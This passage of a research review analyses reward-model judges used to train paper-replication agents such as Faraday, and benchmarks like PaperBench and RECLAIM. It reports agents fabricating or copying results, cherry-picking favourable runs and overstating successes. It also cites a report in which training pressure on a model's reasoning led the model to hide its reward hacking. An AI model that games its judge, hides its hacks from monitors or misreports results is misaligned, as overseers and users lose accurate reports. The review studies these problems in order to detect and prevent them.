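A judge with fixed weights and a fixed prompt has consistent biases that a model can learn to exploit during training. Like Replica's judge, the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments graded finished work. The model couldn't see their rubrics, but it still learned to exploit the judges because it could learn from the rewards which kinds of answer scored well. Replica's protection therefore more likely comes from using a strong judge with access to the code, the logs and a computer than from grading the work after it is finished.

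Falck and colleagues' evidence is encouraging but limited. If Faraday had mainly learned to get high scores from the judge without doing better work, experts should disagree with the judge most often when the judge scored Faraday far ahead. The researchers selected sets of three rollouts in which the judge scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both Claude and Codex. Experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 cases, compared with about 14 expected from random ranking, so most of these large leads seem to reflect better work. The other 12 cases deserve a closer look because a judge error large enough to create such a lead would strongly affect training.

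### How much integrity should count

Because integrity makes up only a fifth of Replica's score, cheating can raise the total even when the judge catches it. Faraday's instructions state that fabricated results will score zero, but averaging the five dimensions doesn't guarantee a zero. Subtle cheating, such as running the real experiment and then choosing the one saved version that shows the expected result, might lose no credit on the other four dimensions.

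Suppose an honest rollout would earn 0.6, and choosing a favourable version would raise the score to 0.8. If the judge detects the cheating and sets the integrity score to zero, the overall score falls back to 0.6. The agent therefore does at least as well by cheating, however reliably the judge detects it.

If the builder instead multiplies the whole score by the integrity mark, a rollout caught cheating gets no reward, and cheating becomes the worse choice once the judge catches more than 25% of cases. But an honest rollout wrongly flagged as cheating now loses its entire reward too. If the judge wrongly flags one honest rollout in ten, it has to catch about a third of the cheats to make honesty the better choice. With a capable judge, that tradeoff still seems worthwhile.

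### Judges that read the agent's reasoning

An integrity mark also depends on what the judge reads. The log of a rollout contains the agent's commands and their outputs, and it may include the agent's written reasoning, where the agent sometimes says that it is about to take a shortcut. Lowering the reward because of such statements can teach the agent to stop making them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in the LessWrong post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), estimates the effect of applying training pressure to a model's written reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

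Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, even though the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often. The share of hacks that it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would therefore have wrongly thought it was improving.

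Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at earning reward. This was also one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to an agent that replicates papers.

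The result is a warning about what integrity criteria use as evidence, though such criteria can still be useful. If the judge penalizes an agent for saying "I'll hard-code this curve", the agent learns not to say so and can still hard-code the curve. A penalty for a script that contains a hard-coded curve is harder to avoid, because the agent has to remove the curve or disguise it. The judge therefore has to be good enough at reading code to detect a disguised one.

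The write-up needs different treatment because Replica's rubrics give agents credit for reporting a simplification or a result that doesn't match the paper. A judge that penalized admitted faults more than hidden ones would cancel that credit and train the agent to leave its faults out of the write-up.

For an environment like Replica, the safest arrangement is probably to base the integrity mark on the code, its history, the commands and their outputs, and to hide the agent's reasoning from the judge. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people to suspicious rollouts, as long as its findings don't feed into the reward. When the monitor finds a trick that the judge missed, the builder can add a check for that trick in the code or logs. The judge will miss more cheating in the short run, since an admission in the reasoning is the easiest evidence to find, but the reasoning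 will stay useful for discovering what the judge has overlooked.

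## Training an agent on replication tasks

Faraday is the most fully documented case of an agent trained on replication grades. To make it, Falck and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, a publicly downloadable language model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), on Replica's 242 machine-learning tasks. They kept the 68 AI-for-science tasks for testing. According to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026), they work at Inherent, a start-up building a platform around the agent. Nearly all the evidence about Faraday therefore comes from a company with a financial interest in it.

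### A small model that directs a large one

Faraday delegates its programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran on GPT-5.5 in the final tests. Falck and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-5.5 has 5 trillion parameters, which would make it nearly 200 times as large as Faraday. Since Codex already programs well, training can focus on decisions such as which experiment to run and whether to believe the result.

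Faraday has five basic tools for running commands and reading, listing, searching and editing files. It uses Codex by running a script with a written request. Codex works in the same folder but doesn't receive Faraday's instructions, so the request has to include any details it needs, such as the time limit and the available hardware. The instructions recommend many small requests, because cancelling and restarting one enormous request wastes a lot of the budget.

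One of the figures on precise timing is an example of how this can help. When the network failed to converge, Codex tried to build the finished network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and worked out a training procedure that succeeded. When Codex worked alone on the same figure, it steered the network towards the expected output.

### One training update

By the end of training, each update worked like this:

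1. The software draws ten tasks, spread evenly over the papers' publication dates so that no period dominates. It goes through all 242 tasks before starting again.
2. Faraday attempts each task eight times, which gives 80 rollouts.
3. The judge grades each rollout three times. Each time, it scores the five rubric dimensions and gives a weight to every turn, meaning one message from Faraday and any tool calls it contains.
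4. The software averages the three scores to get the reward, then subtracts the average reward of the other seven rollouts of that task. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
5. The software multiplies the advantage by each turn's weight and adjusts the model. If the advantage is positive, the choices in that turn become more probable, and if it is negative, they become less probable.

Over 659 updates, this comes to about 52,700 rollouts, or 218 attempts at each task.

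Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Late in training, Faraday's rollouts averaged about 50 turns. Without turn weights, a decision to leave out half the experiment would count no more per token than a command that lists the files in a folder.

Suppose a rollout earns 0.62 and the other seven average 0.50, so its advantage is 0.12. It has three turns: a plan of 100 tokens, a request to Codex of 300 tokens and a write-up of 600 tokens. The judge gives the plan three times the weight of each of the other turns. The software then rescales the weights so that

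Σ *u*ₖ*n*ₖ = Σ *n*ₖ,

where *u*ₖ is the weight of turn *k* and *n*ₖ is its number of tokens. The weights become 2.5, 0.83 and 0.83. Each token in the plan gets an advantage of 0.30 and every other token gets 0.10. The average over all 1,000 tokens is still 0.12, so the weights redistribute the credit without increasing it.

The weights change how strongly training encourages or discourages a turn, but not which of the two it does. If a rollout scores below its group's average, training discourages even its best turn, and discourages the turns with the highest weights most. In such a rollout, the judge should therefore give high weights to the turns that caused the bad result, not to the best ones.

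The judge gave more weight to the early and middle parts of rollouts and to turns that delegated work to Codex. This seems reasonable, since most of the important decisions happen there. But Falck and colleagues compared the judge's scores with expert opinion and did not do the same for its turn weights.

Because rollouts are long, the software updates the model while they are still running, and the model may be several updates ahead of the version that produced a given rollout. Falck and colleagues capped this gap at three to six updates and added three protections. Once a token's probability has risen by 35% or fallen by 15% from its value when Faraday wrote it, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. It also ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. A small penalty helps keep the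 model close to the original Qwen.

### The stages of training

Falck and colleagues changed the recipe several times, partly to save money and partly to keep training stable.

| Updates | Model behind Codex | Time per task | Gradings per rollout | Credit within a rollout | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | 1 | Same for every turn | |
| 101–382 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | 1 | Same for every turn | More precise arithmetic when generating rollouts; learning rate doubled |
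| 383–489 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 1 | Same for every turn | |
| 491–635 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 3 | Weighted by turn | |
| 636–659 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 3 | Weighted by turn | Corrected captions in 17% of tasks |

More than half of the training used half-hour attempts and the cheaper coding model, GPT-5.4 mini. To test whether Faraday had become dependent on that model, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 to the last version trained only with GPT-5.4 mini. Its scores on the held-out tasks rose without further training. A better coding model would probably help any agent that directs one, but the result means that developers can train with a cheap coding model and switch to a more expensive one later.

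Grading became a much larger part of the work towards the end. The last 169 updates used three gradings per rollout, about 40,600 in total, slightly more than the first 489 updates combined.

### What happens without turn weights or a coding agent

The researchers tested the turn weights by continuing to train a late version of Faraday with and without them. The average reward rose steadily with the weights but collapsed after about 50 updates without them. Around the time of the collapse, Faraday's choice of words became far more random and then far less varied. The predictions of the model that generated the rollouts had also begun to diverge from those of the model in training, and the gap eventually grew about a hundredfold. Falck and colleagues often see this divergence before a collapse, so it could serve as an early warning.

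The difference is large, but the researchers show only one run of each kind. Faraday had already completed 489 updates with equal credit for every turn, so equal credit doesn't always cause a collapse. It may do so only when rollouts are long or the model has already changed a lot. Falck and colleagues also mention that Xie and colleagues reported negative results with a similar kind of judge-assigned credit, so the details of the method may matter.

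The experiment doesn't show whether the extra gradings helped, because Faraday's training moved from one grading to three at the same time as it introduced turn weights, and the researchers removed only the weights. Averaging the gradings makes the reward less noisy, but nobody knows whether Faraday would have collapsed with a single grading.

In a second experiment, Falck and colleagues trained the original Qwen model to write all the code itself, and called this version Faraday Coder. It earned lower rewards than Faraday after the same number of updates, even though it had an hour per task and Faraday had only 30 minutes at that point. It collapsed after about 300 updates.

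Faraday Coder's lower rewards are not surprising, since it had no help, while Faraday could call on GPT-5.4 mini. The collapse happened even though Faraday Coder used the settings from the end of Faraday's training, which presumably included turn weights. If so, turn weights alone don't guarantee stable training.

Training on rubric scores can also stop helping without a collapse. *Autorubric* describes a small run on 402 instruction-following prompts, a fifth of them kept for validation. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. Saving versions throughout training is therefore safer than assuming the last one is the best.

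### How well Faraday did

For the final comparison, Falck and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task and averaged the scores. Every agent had an hour and the same share of a processor. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's coding software, Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude and Codex on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. It had trained on these tasks, so some of its lead must come from practice. On the held-out AI-for-science tasks, it beat both on 60%, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of the tasks, so 60% is a clear lead by the judge's scores.

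The original Qwen model had the same tools as Faraday, including Codex with GPT-5.5, but did worse than every other agent. Training took it from last place to first, so the tools alone can't explain Faraday's scores.

The comparison with Claude and Codex is less controlled, because neither had a second agent to direct, as Faraday did. Falck and colleagues did not test an off-the-shelf Claude or GPT-5.5 in Faraday's role. A frontier model might do just as well in that role without extra training, which would make the method much less useful to a builder. The comparison also leaves out Claude Opus 5, a newer model that the researchers used elsewhere in the paper to label Faraday's discoveries.

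Claude rewrote Codex's instructions over 24 rounds, but Codex barely improved and the gap remained. The researchers conclude that prompting doesn't appear able to achieve what training did. However, Codex had only one pass through the training tasks while Faraday had about 27, and Claude had to fit everything it learned into one set of instructions.

In the rewritten instructions, Claude wrote that agents often submitted their work with more than 40 minutes left, and called the advice against this "the most-ignored rule". Much of Faraday's advantage over Codex was in experimental effort, so Faraday may have learned to keep working when Codex would have stopped. This habit is valuable in a researcher, but less impressive than better scientific judgement.

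Falck and colleagues also tried eight full-scale replications, with up to eight hours and eight processors for each. Faraday had a higher average score than Claude and won on five of the eight. Each agent tried each task only once, and if the agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five tasks 36% of the time. The experiment shows that Faraday can work for much longer than it did in training, but the results are weak evidence about which agent is better at that scale.

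The researchers also describe "moments of insight" within rollouts. They chose nine held-out tasks at random, took the best of Faraday's eight attempts at each, and plotted the judge's score for the best figure so far. The scores rise over the hour, and Falck and colleagues infer that Faraday has learned to value insights for their own sake. But the best score so far can never fall, and picking the best of eight attempts makes a large rise more likely. The plots show that Faraday improves its figures without seeing a score, but they don't show why it does so.

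### Better replication or a better fit to the judge?

The same GPT-5.5 judge that trained Faraday also graded the final tests. Testing on new papers helps to rule out memorised solutions, but not habits that earn high scores from this particular judge, because those could work just as well on new papers.

A fairly small bias would be enough to explain Faraday's average lead of 6% over Claude on the held-out tasks. The overall score is the mean of five dimensions, so an undeserved 0.3 on one of them adds 0.06 to the total.

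Such a bias is most likely in the assessment of experimental effort. In one sample rubric, the judge assesses effort from "observable engagement", such as fixing a bug and rerunning the experiment. Doing this often improves the work, but an agent could also earn credit for visible repairs and reruns that added little, while an agent that got the experiment right the first time would leave the judge less to observe. At least one other sample rubric guards against this by giving full marks for a clean first attempt.

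Claude's failed attempt to improve Codex's instructions is mild evidence against simple gaming of the judge. Claude saw the judge's feedback and was trying to raise the score. If a few easily described tricks could have added several points, Claude would probably have found them and passed them on to Codex. This doesn't rule out subtler adaptation to the judge, because training can produce habits that are hard to put into words.

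#### What experts preferred

The best independent evidence is the study in which eleven experts ranked rollouts without knowing which agent had produced each one. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), and preferred it to Claude in 80% and to Codex in 88%. The rollouts came from 29 tasks, 18 from the training set and 11 from the held-out set.

Faraday's work therefore seems to have been better in most of these cases. But Falck and colleagues included only rollouts where the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals, which selects cases where Faraday did unusually well or its rivals did unusually badly. They say the study can't show which agent experts would prefer on average.

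Falck and colleagues are less careful in their summary on Inherent's website, where they describe Faraday, without qualification, as better than both rivals at replicating research.

Adding rollouts in which the judge scored Claude at least 0.2 higher than Faraday would be useful. If experts confirmed Claude's large leads much more often than Faraday's, the judge probably scores Faraday too high.

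Falck and colleagues may already have the data to test whether experts prefer later Faraday rollouts to earlier ones. In their separate study of the judge, experts ranked rollouts from four periods between updates 143 and 635, and the researchers used these rankings to measure agreement with the judge. If the experts' rankings rose steadily across the four periods, that would be direct evidence that training had improved the work in the experts' judgment, though only on the ten training tasks in that study.

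#### What the rollouts contain

The researchers also read through the rollouts where Faraday had its largest leads. In several of them, Faraday's advantage is something that anyone can check in the code:

- One figure concerns the Darwin-Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents repeatedly modify themselves. Faraday ran the search for better agents and transferred the best one to new settings. The rival agent skipped the search and wrote in an agent that the search had supposedly found.
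- For a chemistry paper, Faraday built a model that could turn points in its internal map of molecules back into new molecules, as the original did. Codex's version couldn't do this, so every molecule in its figure came from the dataset.
- For a paper on materials discovery, Faraday repeated the experiment five times at each dataset size and reported the spread. Codex ran each size once. The figure also tests models on atoms at a higher temperature than in training, but Codex's code had no temperature setting, so the difference shown on its axis wasn't real.

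These are real scientific differences that would be hard to explain as a quirk of the judge, but they aren't typical. Across the training tasks, Faraday was only about level with Claude on implementing the paper's method and on integrity. The selected examples therefore give good support to the claim that Faraday is a more rigorous scientist, but the average scores give much less.

The comparison could also include counts of such things from every rollout. A program could often extract the number of repeated runs or the share of required conditions that an agent tested, and people could check a random sample for hard-coded results. If Faraday did better on these measures too, its high scores would be easier to trust.

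#### What the original authors thought

The original authors commented on Faraday's version of one figure from each of four replicated papers, two in the training set and two in the held-out set. One author praised a "nice and clever toy task design", and another observed that Faraday's implementation followed an equation in the paper more closely. Criticisms included an overly easy test problem, convoluted code and the write-up, in which one author called a paragraph on dataset design "particularly bad".

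The comments suggest that Faraday produces serious but uneven work. These authors know what their experiments were meant to show, so they can notice problems that another expert might miss. But they commented on only four figures and did not compare Faraday's attempts with Claude's or Codex's, so their comments can't show whether Faraday's lead is real.

#### Tests that could settle it

The cheapest improvement would be to regrade exactly the same held-out rollouts with a judge from another company. In *Autorubric*'s training experiment, the researchers checked their result with a second judge but also generated new answers for it to grade. The second result was in the expected direction, but they called it inconclusive because both the judge and the answers had changed.

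A benchmark with a fixed target would be a more independent test. RECLAIM, by Salunkhe and colleagues, requires the agent to produce one number within a stated tolerance, then audits how the agent obtained it. Any faithful method passes the audit, so Faraday wouldn't need to imitate the original paper's approach. A judge still has to decide whether the method was faithful, but a better-looking figure or a longer record of effort can't make up for a wrong number.

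To take PaperBench, Faraday would also need to adapt to a different kind of task. Falck and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of tasks might eventually produce an agent general enough to do so. Until Faraday does well on a test that its developers didn't design, we can conclude that training improved some of its replications, but we don't know how much of the average gain is real.

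### Other agents and the market for tasks

The only public evidence for training agents on replication currently comes from this system. Other recent projects use similar material but improve the software around a model, train a different skill, or build environments without yet training anything in them.

*ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes the first of these approaches. Its system turns passages of a paper into a list of coding requirements, finds related repositories to fill in missing details, and consults both while writing and repairing the code. It had the highest average score on PaperBench Code-Dev among systems using the same model, both with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Gemini 3 Flash. That test doesn't run the code, so the scores reflect how plausible the implementations are without showing whether they would obtain the paper's results.

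*PaperGym* (2026) is closer to Faraday's method, since it trains models with GRPO and rubrics derived from papers, but its models write research proposals and don't run experiments. The two larger models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also grade their own answers during training. This removes the need for a separate judge model, but a model that misses a flaw when writing a proposal may well miss it again when grading. *PaperGym* reports that models trained on its 20,000 examples won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, against 28.2% for models trained in the same way on another dataset.

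In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) used replication to prepare the training environment. They had existing models rebuild the methods of 1,000 papers, using the original code where it was available. They then trained a small model to propose improvements, which a frontier model implemented and tested. The small model never had to replicate a paper itself. Its reward came from measured results, so it couldn't raise the reward with a persuasive write-up.

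In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI built 210 environments in a similar way. One agent designs each task, and another rebuilds the paper's method without seeing the first agent's version. In the main construction run, 189 of the 198 environments that reached this stage passed it, some after repairs. The rebuilt method only had to beat a simple starting solution, so the 95% pass rate is not a replication rate. Wang and colleagues intend the environments for training as well as testing, but they did not update the models' weights in their own experiments.

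*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trains research agents in automatically generated environments. It uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected records of successful work. This avoids some of the instability of reinforcement learning, but if a judge selected the records and accepted faked results, the model would learn to imitate those too.

Companies have begun to offer replication tasks commercially. Snorkel AI, another data company, publishes PaperBench+, a collection of new expert-written tasks, some of which cover several papers. The company presents it mainly as a harder benchmark for frontier laboratories and doesn't say that anyone has trained a model on it.

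Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether a laboratory is training on replication tasks at a much larger scale than Inherent. Even the companies that sell training environments often don't know exactly how their customers use them, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. One founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to generate good examples for a model to imitate.

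## What a high replication score shows

In April 2025, the best agent in PaperBench's main test, which grades code, experiments and results, scored 21%. In August 2026, Qwen, the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported 93% for its model Qwen3.8-Max on a different test, which grades only whether the code looks right to a judge. Agents became much better at this work in those sixteen months, but the two scores are not directly comparable.

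### Scores on the full test

Starace and colleagues ran six models three times on each of PaperBench's twenty papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 second with 13.2%. The other four scored between 2.6% and 6.0%. Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming either that it had finished or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve.

The researchers then changed the software around the model so that it could not stop before its time ran out, and told it to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. o1 overtook Claude, although neither model had changed. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have stayed ahead if they had removed the option to stop and changed nothing else. A PaperBench score therefore depends on the software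 and instructions as well as the model. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 made much less difference, adding only 1.6 points.

For a human baseline, the researchers hired eight people who had or were pursuing a machine-learning PhD. They collected three attempts at each of four papers, matching people to the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks under much the same rules as the agents and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. On the three papers with 48 hours of tracked work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 scored 26.6%.

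The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it sets the best of three people against o1's average over repeated runs. It also covers only three papers, which is a very small sample. The change in scores over time is more informative than the final gap. o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and earned most of its credit in the first hour, but it made little use of the remaining time to improve the code, and its score barely rose. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about 24 hours.

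The human score also shows how demanding the full test is. Skilled people who had chosen a suitable paper and worked on it for 48 hours still earned less than half of the credit.

### What the 93% leaves out

All of the recent scores below come from PaperBench Code-Dev, the version that grades only the Code Development leaves.

| Who did the work | What counted | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
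| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Code, runs and results | o3-mini | 21.0% |
| o1, unable to stop early | Code, runs and results | o3-mini | 24.4% |
| Best of three human attempts, on three papers | Code, runs and results | o3-mini | 41.4% |
| o1, unable to stop early | Code only | o3-mini | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Code only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Code only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% |
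| Claude Fable 5 | Code only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Code only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |

The fairest baseline for Qwen3.8-Max's progress is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, not Claude's 21.0% on the full test, because switching from the full test to Code-Dev raised o1's score by 19 points with the same agent software.

A Code-Dev score is also a poor guide to the full score. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the two for o1, which means that one accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the other. The line that best fits their data is

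full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05.

For a Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the formula gives 24.5%, almost exactly what o1 achieved. For 93%, it gives 47%. That isn't a forecast for Qwen3.8-Max, because the formula describes one older model whose final scripts typically ran for minutes, and a newer agent may be much better at running experiments. The 93% alone doesn't determine the full score. If code carried half the weight throughout the rubric, an agent with 93% of the code credit could have a full score anywhere from 46.5%, if nothing ran, to 96.5%, if everything ran and matched.

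Qwen also used a different judge, Claude Opus 4.6 instead of o3-mini. On JudgeEval, o3-mini did worst on the leaves that Code-Dev keeps. A judge that wrongly fails a sixth of correct leaves would give a perfect submission only 83%, so some of the rise since 2025 could come from the new judge passing more correct code, and some could come from it passing more incorrect code. Qwen does not report how Claude Opus 4.6 compares with human graders on these leaves. Regrading o1's old submissions with the new judge would be an easy way to separate better agents from more generous grading.

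Longer submissions may also score higher, since an agent that writes more code has more chances to satisfy a leaf. OpenAI corrects for a similar effect on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by deducting points for long answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1's raw score is 64.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol's is 55.6, but GPT-5.1's answers are more than twice as long. After the correction, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 57.0 to 50.9. PaperBench has no such correction, and nobody knows whether one would change its rankings.

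Comparisons within Qwen's own table avoid most of these problems because they use the same judge and the same conditions (three runs of at most 12 hours each). The jump from 64.8% for Qwen3.7-Max to 93.0% for its successor is too large to dismiss. The order of the top three models is less certain because their scores are within 4.2 points of each other and Qwen gives no margins of error. Qwen also warns that Fable 5's results may involve fallbacks, which presumably means that another model handled some requests.

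Qwen3.8-Max's lead also doesn't extend to other coding tests. In the same table, Fable 5 beats it on two software engineering tests, by 80.0 to 67.7 on SWE-bench Pro and by 70.0 to 56.6 on DeepSWE. Qwen3.8-Max may be particularly good at turning papers into code, its style may suit the judge, or it may have memorized more of the authors' code during training. Scores on the full test, broken down by leaf type, would help distinguish these explanations, but Qwen published only the Code-Dev average.

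### How an agent earns credit without the result

Credit and replication can part in several ways, and each needs a different check.

| What the agent does | Leaves it can still pass | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes plausible code but never runs it | Code Development | Execution leaves, graded after a fresh run |
| Puts the expected numbers into the output | Result Match | Tracing each number to the run that produced it |
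| Substitutes a simpler method | Execution, sometimes Result Match | Code Development leaves that specify the method |
| Keeps only the most favourable run | All three types | A log of every run, or a rerun with new random seeds |
| Runs a fair but smaller experiment that misses the number | Code Development, often Execution | Result Match leaves, with their own score |

Few studies have counted these failures. The best evidence on how often most of them happen comes from RECLAIM, the benchmark that fixes one target number per paper. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the record of each of their 400 attempts and label the main reason for success or failure. The labels are less reliable than human ones would be, and most of the papers came with the authors' code, which PaperBench forbids agents to use.

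In 13 attempts, the agent never launched an experiment. Ten of these were on papers without released code, where the agent had to write everything itself. This failure would not lower a Code-Dev score.

A much more common failure, with 63 cases, was to write a version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An agent that did this would still get Execution credit for running the code, even if the code was wrong. The successful agents that had to rebuild a method tested the rebuilt part against some quantity in the paper before using computing time on the main experiment.

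In nine attempts, the agent presented a number from the authors' released files as its own result. RECLAIM's grader, Claude Sonnet 5, is instructed not to rely on the agent's report and to trace every number to the run that produced it. If the grader finds a copied or hard-coded number in place of a real result, the scoring program sets the whole score to zero. PaperBench has no such rule, so a copied number could still earn credit there for matching the result.

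Agents more often made substitutions. They ran the wrong experiment in 46 attempts and measured the wrong released model or file in another 38. Carelessness doesn't explain all of these substitutions, because on seven papers the released settings differed from those in the paper.

Two attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent in the study, show when a substitution is acceptable. On one paper, the original scoring program needed too much memory, so the agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. On another, a software package would not install, so the agent replaced it with its own version without testing that the two behaved alike, and the grader disqualified the replacement. A Code Development leaf might have passed or failed both substitutions, depending on how strict it was.

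Choosing a favourable run is the hardest of these to detect. When Codex selected the one saved version of a network that showed the expected behaviour, its figure came from a real experiment with real code, so tracing the figure to its source would not reveal the problem. PaperBench's fresh run would not reveal it either if the agent had stored the favourable random seed, the number that fixes the experiment's chance elements, because the script would produce the same result. If an ineffective method shows the expected pattern in one run out of five, an agent that tries ten seeds has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once, so the judge needs to know about the other nine runs as well as the one reported.

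The last row of the table covers honest work whose result doesn't match the paper's, as happened in 76 of the RECLAIM attempts. This was more common when the agent had to train the model itself (37 of 132) than when it could use a released one (24 of 136), which makes sense because training adds randomness. In PaperBench, such an agent still gets credit for writing and running the code, so readers can't tell from the total score alone that the result didn't match.

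### Partial credit rises faster than replication

RECLAIM's grader scores each attempt from 0 to 10 and counts 8 or more as a successful reproduction. An agent's average score, which includes partial credit, can therefore be compared with the number of results it reproduced in the same attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 5.13 but reproduced only 27 of the 100 target results. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent, averaged 3.03 and reproduced 10.

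The gap was especially clear on papers where the agent had the authors' code but had to train the model. The share of attempts that scored at least 6 ranged from 27% for the weakest agent to 70% for the best, but the share that reproduced the result ranged only from 15% to 27%. Better agents got much further into the work but didn't finish it much more often. An increase in an average rubric score could hide the same pattern, particularly on PaperBench, where most leaves concern the steps before a result.

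More computing power would probably not have closed the gap, because failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, agents used 6.2% of their time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. This resembles o1's early plateau on PaperBench, though these agents were more than a year newer.

RECLAIM still needs a good judge, even though its outcome is simpler. Three people graded the attempts, one person per attempt, without seeing the automatic grades. The automatic grader's verdicts on success agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82, about the same as PaperBench's 0.83. But while a wrong verdict on one PaperBench leaf usually moves the score only slightly, a wrong verdict in RECLAIM marks a failed reproduction as successful, or the reverse.

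### Do newer agents still make up results?

Chen, Xiong and colleagues tested coding agents on open-ended machine-learning research in *MLR-Bench* (2025) and reported that the agents often produced fabricated or invalid experimental results, about 80% of the time in one comparison. This figure includes results that were invalid for reasons other than fabrication, so it overstates how often agents made up results.

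Newer agents still do this, but the available rates vary widely with the situation. The nine copied numbers in RECLAIM amount to about 2% of attempts. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 80%, because the tasks and definitions differ. Agents also differ in whether they overstate their success. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions when the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when the grader confirmed 27.

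OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, shows how much pressure to give an answer can affect a model's honesty. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real conversations, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes inventing facts and lying about which tools the model had run. But when OpenAI asked about charts with the images removed and demanded a bare answer, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 gave one 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser instructions, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 54%.

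A replication task can create the same pressure if it requires a results file with a number in every row, and the physics agents in PRBench invented data for this reason. Giving some credit for an honest "not obtained" would reduce the temptation to invent numbers.

As outright invention becomes rarer, subtler errors may account for more of the false claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) concerns numbers that do appear in an agent's result files but belong to a different experiment or measurement. It describes a program that reads an agent's paper, extracts the numerical claims and gives each one of three verdicts:

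- certified: a result file contains the number, and the surrounding information identifies it as the claimed quantity more clearly than chance would explain
- unattributed: the number is there, but nothing identifies it as the claimed quantity
- untraced: no result file contains the number at the stated precision.

Long experiments produce so many numbers that a search for the number can find a match by chance. If an agent's files contain 300 accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is about a 95% chance that at least one matches an invented accuracy with two decimal places. The program therefore tests each match against decoys. It also ignores numbers in the agent's prose and code, since an agent can write those without running anything.

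Even a certified number may come from the wrong experiment, or from a script that writes a fixed value to a result file. *Beyond the Text* (2026) goes further by running the code. Its system links each claim in a paper to the code that should support it and works out what to run. A reviewing agent then runs the code and collects evidence for each claim. Both systems check papers that agents wrote about their own experiments, but a replication judge could use the same methods on a submission's write-up.

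### Grading the claims instead of the steps

A grader can list a paper's claims and judge each against the evidence, rather than give credit for each step as PaperBench does. *VERITAS* (2026), by Liu, Tjiaranata and Tan, describes a general tool that works this way. Given a paper, its code or both, the tool extracts the claims, runs the method, fixes problems as they arise and judges every claim against the results. It returns the repaired code, a log that rates the severity of every fix, and a score that weights each claim by its importance.

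The log is valuable because a replication may succeed only after a change that alters the experiment, and a reader can't tell this from a single percentage. Correcting a file path is harmless, for example, but replacing a dataset may not be.

Grading only the claims would change the scores a lot. In the earlier invented example, two agents each scored 62.5%, one with no matching results and one with a matching ablation. With the same claim weights of 3 and 1, the first agent would instead score 0% and the second 25%. These scores would better reflect what each agent had replicated, but a weak agent would mostly score zero and so learn little from them in training.

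Liu and colleagues tested their tool on 65 papers in computer science, social science, medicine and astrophysics, drawn from CORE-Bench and ReplicationBench. The tool beat two versions of Claude Code running on the same model on every measure. These tests don't show how closely its scores would agree with PaperBench's, since that would require both methods to grade the same submissions.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) also builds each task around a claim that a grader can verify, and extends the idea to twelve research areas. It compares earlier benchmarks on whether they replay the work to verify results, and says PaperBench doesn't. That seems harsh for the full test, which reruns every submission's script, but accurate for Code-Dev.

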